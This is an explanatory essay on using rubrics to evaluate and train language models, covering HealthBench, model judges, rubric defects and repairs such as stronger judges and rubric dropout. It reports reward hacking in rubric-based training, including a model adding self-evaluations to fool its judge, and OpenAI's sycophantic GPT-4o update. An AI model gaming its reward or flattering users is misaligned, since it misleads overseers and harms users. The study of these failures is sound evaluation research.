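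Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether a rubric could supply the scores for reinforcement learning in medicine and science. They point out that an answer key is a rubric with one criterion, "matches the correct answer".

"Rubrics as Rewards" started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question, usually after seeing a reference answer, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and the training algorithm made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

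The researchers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit method, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added the results:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls were worded so that an answer earned credit for avoiding the fault. In the implicit method, the judge saw the whole rubric with its labels and gave the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10.

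Both methods improved on the original model, and the implicit one did best overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would take a score of 20 to about 26. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

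With the implicit method, rubric writers don't have to choose exact weights, and the judge can consider how the criteria interact. But the score is harder to explain. A developer can trace answer B's explicit score of 0.6 to the penalty for the cold remedy, whereas the implicit score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show how much the dangerous claim counted. The better result may be worth that loss in training, but itemised verdicts are more useful for deciding whether a system is safe to release.

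In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. They used the implicit method for all the rubric results in this table.

| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A simple rating | 23.9% |
| A rating by a judge who saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
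| HealthBench's physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat the simple rating, but the reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. Showing it to the judge raised the score by 7.8 points without a rubric, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric made without the reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than the simple rating with the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues call that difference significant, but it is too small to rely on. For comparison, in *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trained open medical models, a score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations had a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus two points.

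The same caution applies to the tests of individual design choices. The full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, so this experiment doesn't support either feature. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes other models will make. That explanation fits the AI Overviews study, in which pitfalls written by physicians did catch real errors.

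GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the final HealthBench test, so the trained models may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. HealthBench is itself a rubric benchmark, which favours models trained on rubrics. No physicians read the trained models' answers, and reward hacking could have raised some scores without improving the advice. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have correct answers.

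### Who should write the rubric

In the table above, model-written rubrics made with a reference answer did about as well as the physicians' own. This is encouraging for developers who can't pay for 28 hours of work per task, but these rubrics still relied on the expertise in the reference answer. Having a good answer to work from mattered more than which model wrote the rubric. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models produced scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and the largest models had only a small advantage.

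A model that writes a rubric may also copy a question's mistakes into the criteria. One science question in the training set asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The model-written rubric awards 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A careful answer that questioned the word could therefore score lower than one that treated it as real.

A sensible approach is to have a model draft the criteria from a good reference answer and an expert delete, correct and add to them. Sharma and colleagues argue that reviewers may anchor on the draft and overlook what it leaves out, so people wrote all the criteria in ResearchRubrics. A team can reduce that risk by having the expert list the most important criteria and the most dangerous errors before reading the draft.

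### Checking the judge against people

Even with good criteria, a rubric score depends on the judge, so a team that uses a model judge should still compare its scores with human scores.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful version of this check. The researchers picked three cases at random for each of 53 conditions, 159 in all, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro answer them. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged every criterion without seeing each other's verdicts or the model judge's. The researchers then measured how well each physician agreed with the other two, with a fourth physician settling their disagreements. This gave a human standard for the model judge to meet.

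They considered the judge acceptable if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is too generous, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes it easier for a poor judge to pass. Requiring the bottom of the interval to be above some minimum would be safer. The check also used only DeepSeek's answers, and a judge that grades those fairly may not do so for a model with a very different style.

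HealthBench includes a set of physicians' verdicts for testing judges. On a sample of 3,000 verdicts, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more (a macro-F1 of 0.707) than physicians agreed with one another (0.681). *MeditronFO* reports similar figures for a smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 on the full set of 29,511 verdicts, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

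Both judges are therefore about as good as another physician on this test, but physicians don't agree very closely with each other. The test also covers only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. Most criteria in the full benchmark are specific to one conversation, and a judge could be too lenient on those without anyone noticing.

The *MeditronFO* results suggest that this happens. They include scores from three judges for the same model, gpt-oss-120b, at the same low reasoning effort.

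| Judge | Full HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

OpenAI ran the GPT-4.1 evaluation separately, so GPT-4.1 didn't grade exactly the same answers as Gemma and Qwen. Gemma and Qwen did grade the same answers, and their scores still differed by 9.4 points on the full benchmark. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced them. Adding a constant can't correct for a change of judge, because Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the specific ones.

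### Where HealthBench scores stand

OpenAI reports that scores on the full benchmark rose from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, released in August 2025. On the Hard version, scores rose from zero for GPT-4o to 46.2% for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 95.7% on the Consensus version, which leaves little room to tell newer models apart.

Inspect Evals reports lower scores from a December 2025 run that used 250 conversations and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-5.1 and o3 both scored about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 42%. OpenAI had reported 60% for o3, so the change of judge and the smaller sample may together explain the drop of about ten points. Comparing GPT-5.1's 50% with GPT-5's 67% would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had become much worse at medical advice.

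OpenAI still uses HealthBench for its current models. In September 2026, it corrected its published results for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Google's AI Overviews that month earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They lost most of their accuracy points for missing content rather than false statements.

These totals are useful for tracking one developer's models over time under the same judge. They are weak evidence of whether a model is safe for patients, because a model that scores 67% may or may not make occasional dangerous claims. The rate of harmful claims, such as the 22.2% for AI Overviews, is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

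### Criteria change during grading

People often work out what they want by reading outputs, so a rubric can change after grading begins. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners graded model outputs with a tool that helped them develop criteria. They needed criteria to grade, but as they graded, they added new ones after seeing faults they hadn't expected and reinterpreted others. The paper calls this "criteria drift".

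Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but the finding is consistent with Sadler's account of latent criteria. A practitioner who adds a criterion has usually learned something about the task, unlike a tired grader whose standards slip.

Suppose the doctor in the paracetamol example had started with only the three positive criteria. After scoring 30 answers, she reads one that recommends a cold remedy on top of the full dose, and she adds the penalty. She then has to recheck the first 30, because some may contain the same advice and she wasn't looking for it. Otherwise, any early answers with that advice will score too high, and a system whose answers came first will have an unfair advantage.

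The practical solution is to separate writing the rubric from using it. The doctor drafts her criteria, grades a varied set of practice answers and revises the criteria until grading new answers no longer leads her to change them. She then finalises the rubric and applies it to answers she hasn't seen. The practice answers should come from several systems, since a rubric based on one model's mistakes will penalise that model more thoroughly than others.

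A fixed rubric will still go out of date as models change. A new model may stop recommending cold remedies but start inventing a study to support its advice, and the old rubric would have no penalty for that. The doctor can add one, but she should then give the rubric a new version number and regrade every system she wants to compare.

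## How rubrics fail, in use and in training

A rubric can be faulty as written, because its criteria are vague, too strict or incomplete. It can also fail in use, when a judge gives an answer credit for something the answer doesn't contain. These faults make some scores wrong in an evaluation, but they do more harm in training, because a model that learns from the scores will produce more of whatever earns undeserved points.

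### Defects in the text of a rubric

*RIFT* (Qi et al., April 2026) examined 85 rubrics and sorted their defects into eight kinds. People and models tended to make different mistakes. Among the human-written rubrics, 63% were misaligned with the task or too rigid, while 87% of the generated ones used subjective language. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. If so, a single human-written rubric shifts its group's figure by about five points. The contrast is still plausible, because an expert who has one good answer in mind may write criteria that reject other good answers, while a model can fall back on words like "clear" and "thorough".

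*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a later version of the list with nine kinds. This table illustrates them with invented examples about the man with flu who asks how much paracetamol he can take.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives clear advice" |
| Nothing to check against | "Agrees with national guidance", when the grader doesn't have the guidance |
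| Several requirements in one | "States the maximum dose and warns about the liver" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about cold remedies that contain paracetamol |
| Misalignment | "Explains how flu spreads" |
| Rigidity | Accepts "eight 500 mg tablets" but not "4 grams" |
| Redundancy | Separate points for "eight 500 mg tablets" and "4 grams" |
| Hackability | "Mentions the liver", which one stray word can satisfy |
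| Miscalibrated weights | More points for suggesting fluids than for the maximum dose |

A careful reader can find most of these defects by going through the criteria one at a time. Bad weights are harder to see, because every criterion may be sensible. Aich and colleagues looked for them in 60 rubrics that experts had written for two benchmarks, GDPval and Terminal-Bench. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential, and a formula that C. H. Lawshe published in 1975 turned the votes into a number:

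content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

A criterion's ratio is (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5, or 0.6, if four of the five panelists vote it essential, and −0.6 if only one does. In 48 of the rubrics, the ratios varied enough to compare with the weights. Ten of those tended to give more weight to the criteria the panel thought less essential.

However, GPT-5.5 played all five expert characters on the panel. The ten rubrics therefore show experts disagreeing with a model about what matters, and the experts may have been right. A team could get a more convincing answer by asking five real specialists to vote.

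A related result, which depends less on who is voting, is that an answer could on average fail one essential criterion, meet all the others and still keep 95% of the points. This happens in any long rubric. If 20 criteria are weighted equally, for example, each is worth only 5%. Adjusting the weights can't help much, which is another reason to use separate pass-or-fail rules.

Aich and colleagues also made 720 deliberately flawed versions of the rubrics to test whether the defects could be detected automatically. In the main test, a simple statistical program picked the right defect out of eight 75.0% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 56.7% of the time by reading the rubric. The comparison favors the program because it measured how each rubric had changed from the original, whereas Claude never saw the two versions side by side.

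Claude's results suggest caution about asking a model to review a rubric. Claude judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics to be sound. Some of them may have had real defects, but a reviewer that reports problems this often does little to help a team decide which rubrics to fix.

The experiment also showed that a measure of rubric quality, the average relevance of the criteria, can be gamed. Merging several criteria into one raised the average because each merged criterion covered more of the task, but it also makes a rubric harder to grade with. A developer who trained a model to write rubrics with high average relevance would get long criteria that each combine several requirements.

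### Damaging answers to test the score

A team can't tell how answers will score on a rubric just by reading it, but it can test the rubric by taking answers it has already scored, making them worse in a known way and scoring them again. If the scores don't fall, either the rubric doesn't penalize the change or the judge missed it.

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu altered answers to questions from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, by reversing the meaning of some sentences, deleting others, or adding irrelevant ones. Scores fell sharply as more sentences were reversed, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. They often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

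A patient would notice if a third of a reply about chest pain concerned something else, and might miss the instruction to call an ambulance. The rubric score falls slowly because the useful sentences still meet their criteria. The padding itself lowers the score only if a criterion penalises irrelevance.

*Judge Reliability Harness* adds the opposite check, which is to edit an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the score stays the same. A team needs both checks, since a judge that lowered its score after every edit would pass the earlier check but be useless. These tests cover only the kinds of edits that someone thought to test. Training a model produces a far greater range of changes and reinforces the ones that raise the score.

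### When the judge gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways that training on a rubric goes wrong. To find faults in the judge, they compared its verdicts with those of stronger judges using the same rubric. To find faults in the rubric, they compared the same judges' preferences with and without it.

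They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that could already follow instructions, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The main runs differed only in their subject and in the judge that supplied the rewards, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a reference panel that was not used in training.

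Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit and calculated:

wrongly credited share = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

If an answer gains credit for three equally weighted criteria and all three panel members judge that it fails one of them, the wrongly credited share is one-third. Credit doesn't count as wrong if even one panel member judges that the answer meets the criterion, so the measure probably understates the problem.

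| Training judge | Agreement with the panel, medicine | Wrongly credited share, medicine | Agreement with the panel, science | Wrongly credited share, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no rise | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no rise |

The agreement figures come from answers that Qwen wrote before training. On those answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with better judges on 83% of medical criteria, a rate that an evaluator might accept. But by the end of training, about 65% of what GPT-4o-mini counted as new progress in medicine was false. Qwen had probably made the easier genuine improvements early, so further reward came mainly from the judge's mistakes. The 65% covers only new credits, not Qwen's total score.

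The harm from the weak judge also showed up on HealthBench, which the researchers didn't use in training. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training, so some of their rewards may have been false too.

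GPT-5.4 then sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state. For example, an answer containing "be careful with other medicines" might get credit for warning about cold remedies that contain paracetamol. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted something too general or merely related, such as a sentence about side effects when the criterion was about liver damage.

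The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both therefore seem to have trouble with the same features of rubrics. Splitting criteria that have several parts would remove one common cause of error without requiring a better judge. Removing the other two requires criteria that specify exactly what the answer has to state.

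Checking each stage of training with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then measured how probable the model found those answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of [log probability without the rubric − log probability with it]

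The gap is normally negative, because the model is more likely to write such answers when it can see the rubric. As it learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the gap moves towards zero. In all four main runs the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score kept rising until about the end of training, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. A developer could instead stop training when the gap stops closing, although this wouldn't show whether the rubric was any good.

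### When the rubric leaves out what matters

The stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the original Qwen with answers from the version trained on medical rubrics with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

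The judges also rated the answers on five qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows how the average rating changed after training.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model's answers were longer and made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The fall in conciseness alone wouldn't prove that the answers were worse, since some readers might accept a longer answer if it is more complete. The fall in factual correctness is harder to defend, particularly in medicine.

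To explain the result, the researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true, or that prohibit something, carried 8.6%. Over training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria that reward containing something to meeting 42.5%, but the share they met of the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

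Rubrics lean this way because it is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer could be bad. A doctor can write down in a few minutes what the man with flu needs to know about paracetamol, but she can't list every possible mistake. An answer might give a child's dose, confuse paracetamol with ibuprofen, invent a study, or bury the maximum dose under six paragraphs about fever. She can add a penalty for each mistake she thinks of, but the next answer may contain a new one. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for developers. An open-ended task has so many relevant criteria, many of them unstated, that checking them all is impractical.

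Rubrics written by physicians are better balanced but still favor content. In HealthBench, criteria that reward content carry 76.1% of the weight and the others 22.5%, which helps explain why padding lowered its scores so little. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same disagreement between judges who had a rubric and judges who didn't when they used HealthBench's criteria.

This explanation fits the results, but the study doesn't prove it, because nobody trained a second model on rubrics with more weight on errors to see whether the decline went away. The models were also small by current standards. The main one has 7 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion. They trained each version once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the exact figures.

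The reference judges are also models, which matters more for the second finding than for the first. When the researchers checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This supports the figures for wrongly credited criteria, but it doesn't establish that people reading without a rubric would prefer the original model's answers. A few physicians comparing a hundred pairs of answers could have settled this.

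### When AI text outscores the experts

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives a good reason for that check. Leading models in the study preferred AI writing to experts' writing even without a rubric. The researchers took good computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original, seeing them in both orders.

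GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each served as writer and as judge. The judge preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) had already reported that models preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners.

When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section, the result became more extreme, with the AI version scoring higher every time. The models in this comparison are newer than most in earlier studies of judging, so the problem isn't confined to weak judges.

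Meta's first rubrics, which another model wrote, were mostly long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. An expert who writes an introduction leaves out most of the results on purpose, because the reader will reach them later. The checklists took points off for each omission and rewarded what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper", a section that repeats material from the whole paper. This is the writing equivalent of the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics, because the rubric rewards coverage but cannot reward a good decision to leave something out.

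Li and colleagues repaired the rubrics by assuming that the experts' sections were better. They tested a general instruction for writing rubrics on sections from eight papers. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, used the cases where the AI version had outscored the expert's to revise the instruction so that the expert's would score higher. On five other papers, the experts took the lead in the fourth of seven rounds. The experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the AI writer's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics rewarded selectivity, concision and keeping to the section's purpose.

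A rubric could score human text above AI text by penalising some harmless habit of AI writing rather than by recognising good text. The researchers instructed Kimi to look for real differences in quality and avoid "superficial tells", but that doesn't guarantee it did. The criteria they describe sound like ones a good editor would use, which is somewhat reassuring.

They then used the revised rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, to write. After two rounds they wrote a third rubric aimed at the faults that remained, and used it only for testing. On a scale where the experts' sections score 10, training raised the model's score on this third rubric from 8.4 to 9.6, which equalled the best score among the leading models they tested.

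The model didn't improve on the second rubric, scoring 10.4 both before and after training, although the researchers had trained on that rubric. Eight of the ten models in the comparison, including an untrained Qwen, beat the human experts on it. The rubric was designed to rank experts first, but it no longer did so when GPT-5.6 used it to score a wider group of writers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may favour their own model and don't fully measure expert writing.

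Li and colleagues tried the same method on stories and Wikipedia articles, with one round of training each. The score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than any other model's. The score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. They partly blame the judge they used in training. In a separate test, one weak judge ranked AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones even with the revised rubrics, so a good rubric still needs a judge that can apply it.

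Few human judgements support these results. Li and colleagues compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred the trained Qwen to the untrained one by 16 to 2. For stories the result was 19 to 1. One of the researchers, Jason Weston, announced in September that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that this claim rested on 38 human judgements and that nobody outside Meta had tested the method.

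Results as lopsided as 16 to 2 and 19 to 1 are very unlikely to be luck. But the readers had designed the method and knew what it was supposed to improve, and they compared the trained model only with the same model before training. Their judgments support the claim that training made a small model write better, but not that it writes as well as experts or better than the leading models.

### Matching the repair to the failure

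A repair can work well on one of these failures and do nothing for another, so it helps to know which one has occurred.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate judge | Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet | Anything the rubric omits |
| Penalties | Known faults that cost nothing | Faults nobody has seen yet |
| A rubric that changes during training | New faults that appear as the model adapts | Faults that the reviser can't recognise |
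| Random omission of criteria | Shortcuts that satisfy the same criteria every time | Errors that every version of the rubric shares |

**A more accurate judge** has the strongest evidence. It reduced false credit in both subjects that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, and it cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even then, judges without the rubric preferred the trained science model to the original on only 37.6% of prompts.

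**Penalties** are the obvious response to rubrics that reward only content. Mahmoud and colleagues mention an earlier project in which models learned to add long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and the researchers proposed criteria against such tricks. Penalties work best for faults like this that someone has already seen in real outputs. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included pitfalls that models had predicted, but these made no difference to training. A team should therefore read its model's outputs before deciding what to penalise.

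**A rubric can be revised during training.** A person or another model reads recent outputs, finds faults that still earn full marks and changes the criteria. Li and colleagues use a version of this with repeated rounds. It is hard to know when to stop. Their procedure is meant to end when the model revising the rubric can no longer find a gap between expert and AI text. In their tests, Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found criteria that favoured the experts, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to, so a team relying on it might have concluded that no gap existed.

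**Random omission of criteria** is meant to make shortcuts unreliable, and it needs no new judge or criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable. A model might, for example, open every answer with a neat bulleted summary, which can satisfy "well organised" whatever the rest of the answer contains. If that criterion counts only half the time, the summary earns reward less consistently.

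Yang and colleagues support this with a calculation. Suppose one answer leads the others by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. Both lead by 4 points on the full rubric. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both lead by 2 on average, but the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for the second answer. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better in several ways. The researchers call this an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

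GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same test answers. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model.

| Test | Criteria ignored | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
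| ResearchQA (science) | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Omission raised scores late in training by 2 points on HealthBench Hard and 7 points in science, but hardly changed the best scores. It slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the science model trained with omission still fell 16.4 points from its peak. A developer who could afford to check with Claude and stop near the peak would have done better than one who used omission and kept training. But Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and omission is more useful to developers who can't afford that check during training. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the 2-point gain is less certain than the 7-point gain, though the gains appeared in most of their other runs too.

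Late in training without omission, every science answer ran until it hit the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and lists of placeholders. Yet GPT-4o-mini's scores for the model kept improving. Anyone who read three of these answers would have seen the problem without a second judge.

Redundant criteria weaken this repair. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only 25% of the time, and otherwise the shortcut still raises the score. Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and ignored each group together, which improved the results further at every model size. But on the medical questions, ignoring about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than ignoring none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the subject.

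They also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers from each other. Late in training, the model trained this way scored 27.0% on HealthBench Hard, below the 28.2% from ordinary training. The criteria that best separate answers may be the ones the model is learning to exploit.

### Sadler's objection to preset criteria

All these repairs work only if a better rubric, or a better way of using it, can bring the score close enough to quality. There may be a limit to this, because criteria affect each other and because some are what Sadler calls latent, coming to mind only when a piece of work breaks them. If Sadler is right, someone can always produce work whose score doesn't match its quality, however carefully the rubric's author chose the criteria.

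His test of a set of criteria is to look for good work that scores badly and poor work that scores well, and the AI studies appear to have found both. The experts' paper sections scored lower than AI text on every generated rubric because the experts had left things out for good reasons. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model whose medical answers scored well on their rubrics, but judges without the rubrics thought these answers were worse than the ones it gave before training.

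An incomplete rubric can still be useful for measuring a system. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot names a dangerous dose can learn this from a rubric that has no criterion for tone. Omissions matter more when a developer trains on the rubric, because training can raise the model's score at the expense of whatever the rubric leaves out. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained became less concise in this way.

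Another reply is to add each latent criterion once a reader discovers it. The rubric then improves over time, and Meta's results suggest that even a few rounds can correct a serious bias. But the revision always comes after the fault. That delay is acceptable for a clumsy introduction if the team can retrain the model, but less so for dangerous advice that patients have already read.

In Gunjal and colleagues' implicit method, the judge reads the whole list of criteria and gives one overall rating. This partly answers the objection that criteria affect each other, but the rating still depends on a judge who is looking mainly for what is on the list.

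Sadler's objection also doesn't show that judges would do better without a rubric. Meta's judges preferred AI text to experts' text before they had a rubric, and an overall verdict from a person or a model can reflect the same blind spots without leaving a list of criteria that anyone can correct. The objection does support trying his test before training starts. A team can collect ten answers that its experts admire and ten polished ones that they would reject, and score them all with the rubric. If the answers they would reject score highest, a model trained on the rubric will probably learn to write more like them.

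## When the numbers and the judgement conflict

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, did well in OpenAI's tests, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI trusted the test results, launched the update and withdrew it within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model.

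| Check | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests of harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
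| A/B test | A small number of users tried the model, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The fault turned out to be sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. None of the testers had flagged it by name, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company released the update because users in the trial had responded well.

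OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its early assessment, OpenAI thought several of the changes had contributed. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

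OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In a post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That criticism is easier to make in hindsight, since there were also good reasons to trust the numbers before the launch.

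### The argument for following the numbers

Someone who favoured the launch could have argued as follows:

1. The tests cover many more conversations than a few experts can read, so chance affects them less.
2. They don't depend on one tester's mood, taste or dislike of change.
3. Other people can check a number and hold the decision-maker to it, whereas "it felt off" could justify almost any decision.
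4. The numbers respond to the quality in dispute.

A larger sample only reduces random error. If people give more thumbs-up ratings to replies that agree with them, a trial with a million users will measure their approval very precisely but won't remove that bias.

The users' verdicts were also biased. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether to launch it. The A/B test therefore partly tested whether the model had learned to please users, so it was weak evidence that pleasing them had made the model better.

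The point about accountability is stronger. OpenAI could work out afterwards which tests had looked good and what they had left out. It would have been much harder to hold anyone to a judgement of "slightly off". But a number can be checkable and still measure the wrong thing, and here the fourth premise was false. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, so good results gave very little information about it.

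### The argument for following the experts

The case for the testers also depends on four conditions. There must be an important fault that no test covers, and the testers must notice it. Their unease must come from that fault and not from unfamiliarity or taste. Finally, delaying a good update must do less harm than launching a bad one.

The GPT-4o update clearly had a fault that the tests didn't cover, but it is less certain that the testers noticed it. OpenAI believes their assessments "were hinting at something important". The testers may have been right that something was wrong without knowing what it was. A complaint about tone could have led the company to make the model less chatty but leave it just as sycophantic.

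The last premise looks reasonable for this update. Users could have kept the old model for a few more weeks with little harm, while the new one encouraged some people to act on impulse. Delaying an update that fixed a dangerous fault would do more harm, because the fault would stay in place.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos explained that companies usually collect their data correctly but measure the wrong thing. That describes OpenAI's mistake well, but a successful executive's saying isn't evidence of how often the anecdotes are right.

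### When expert impressions mislead

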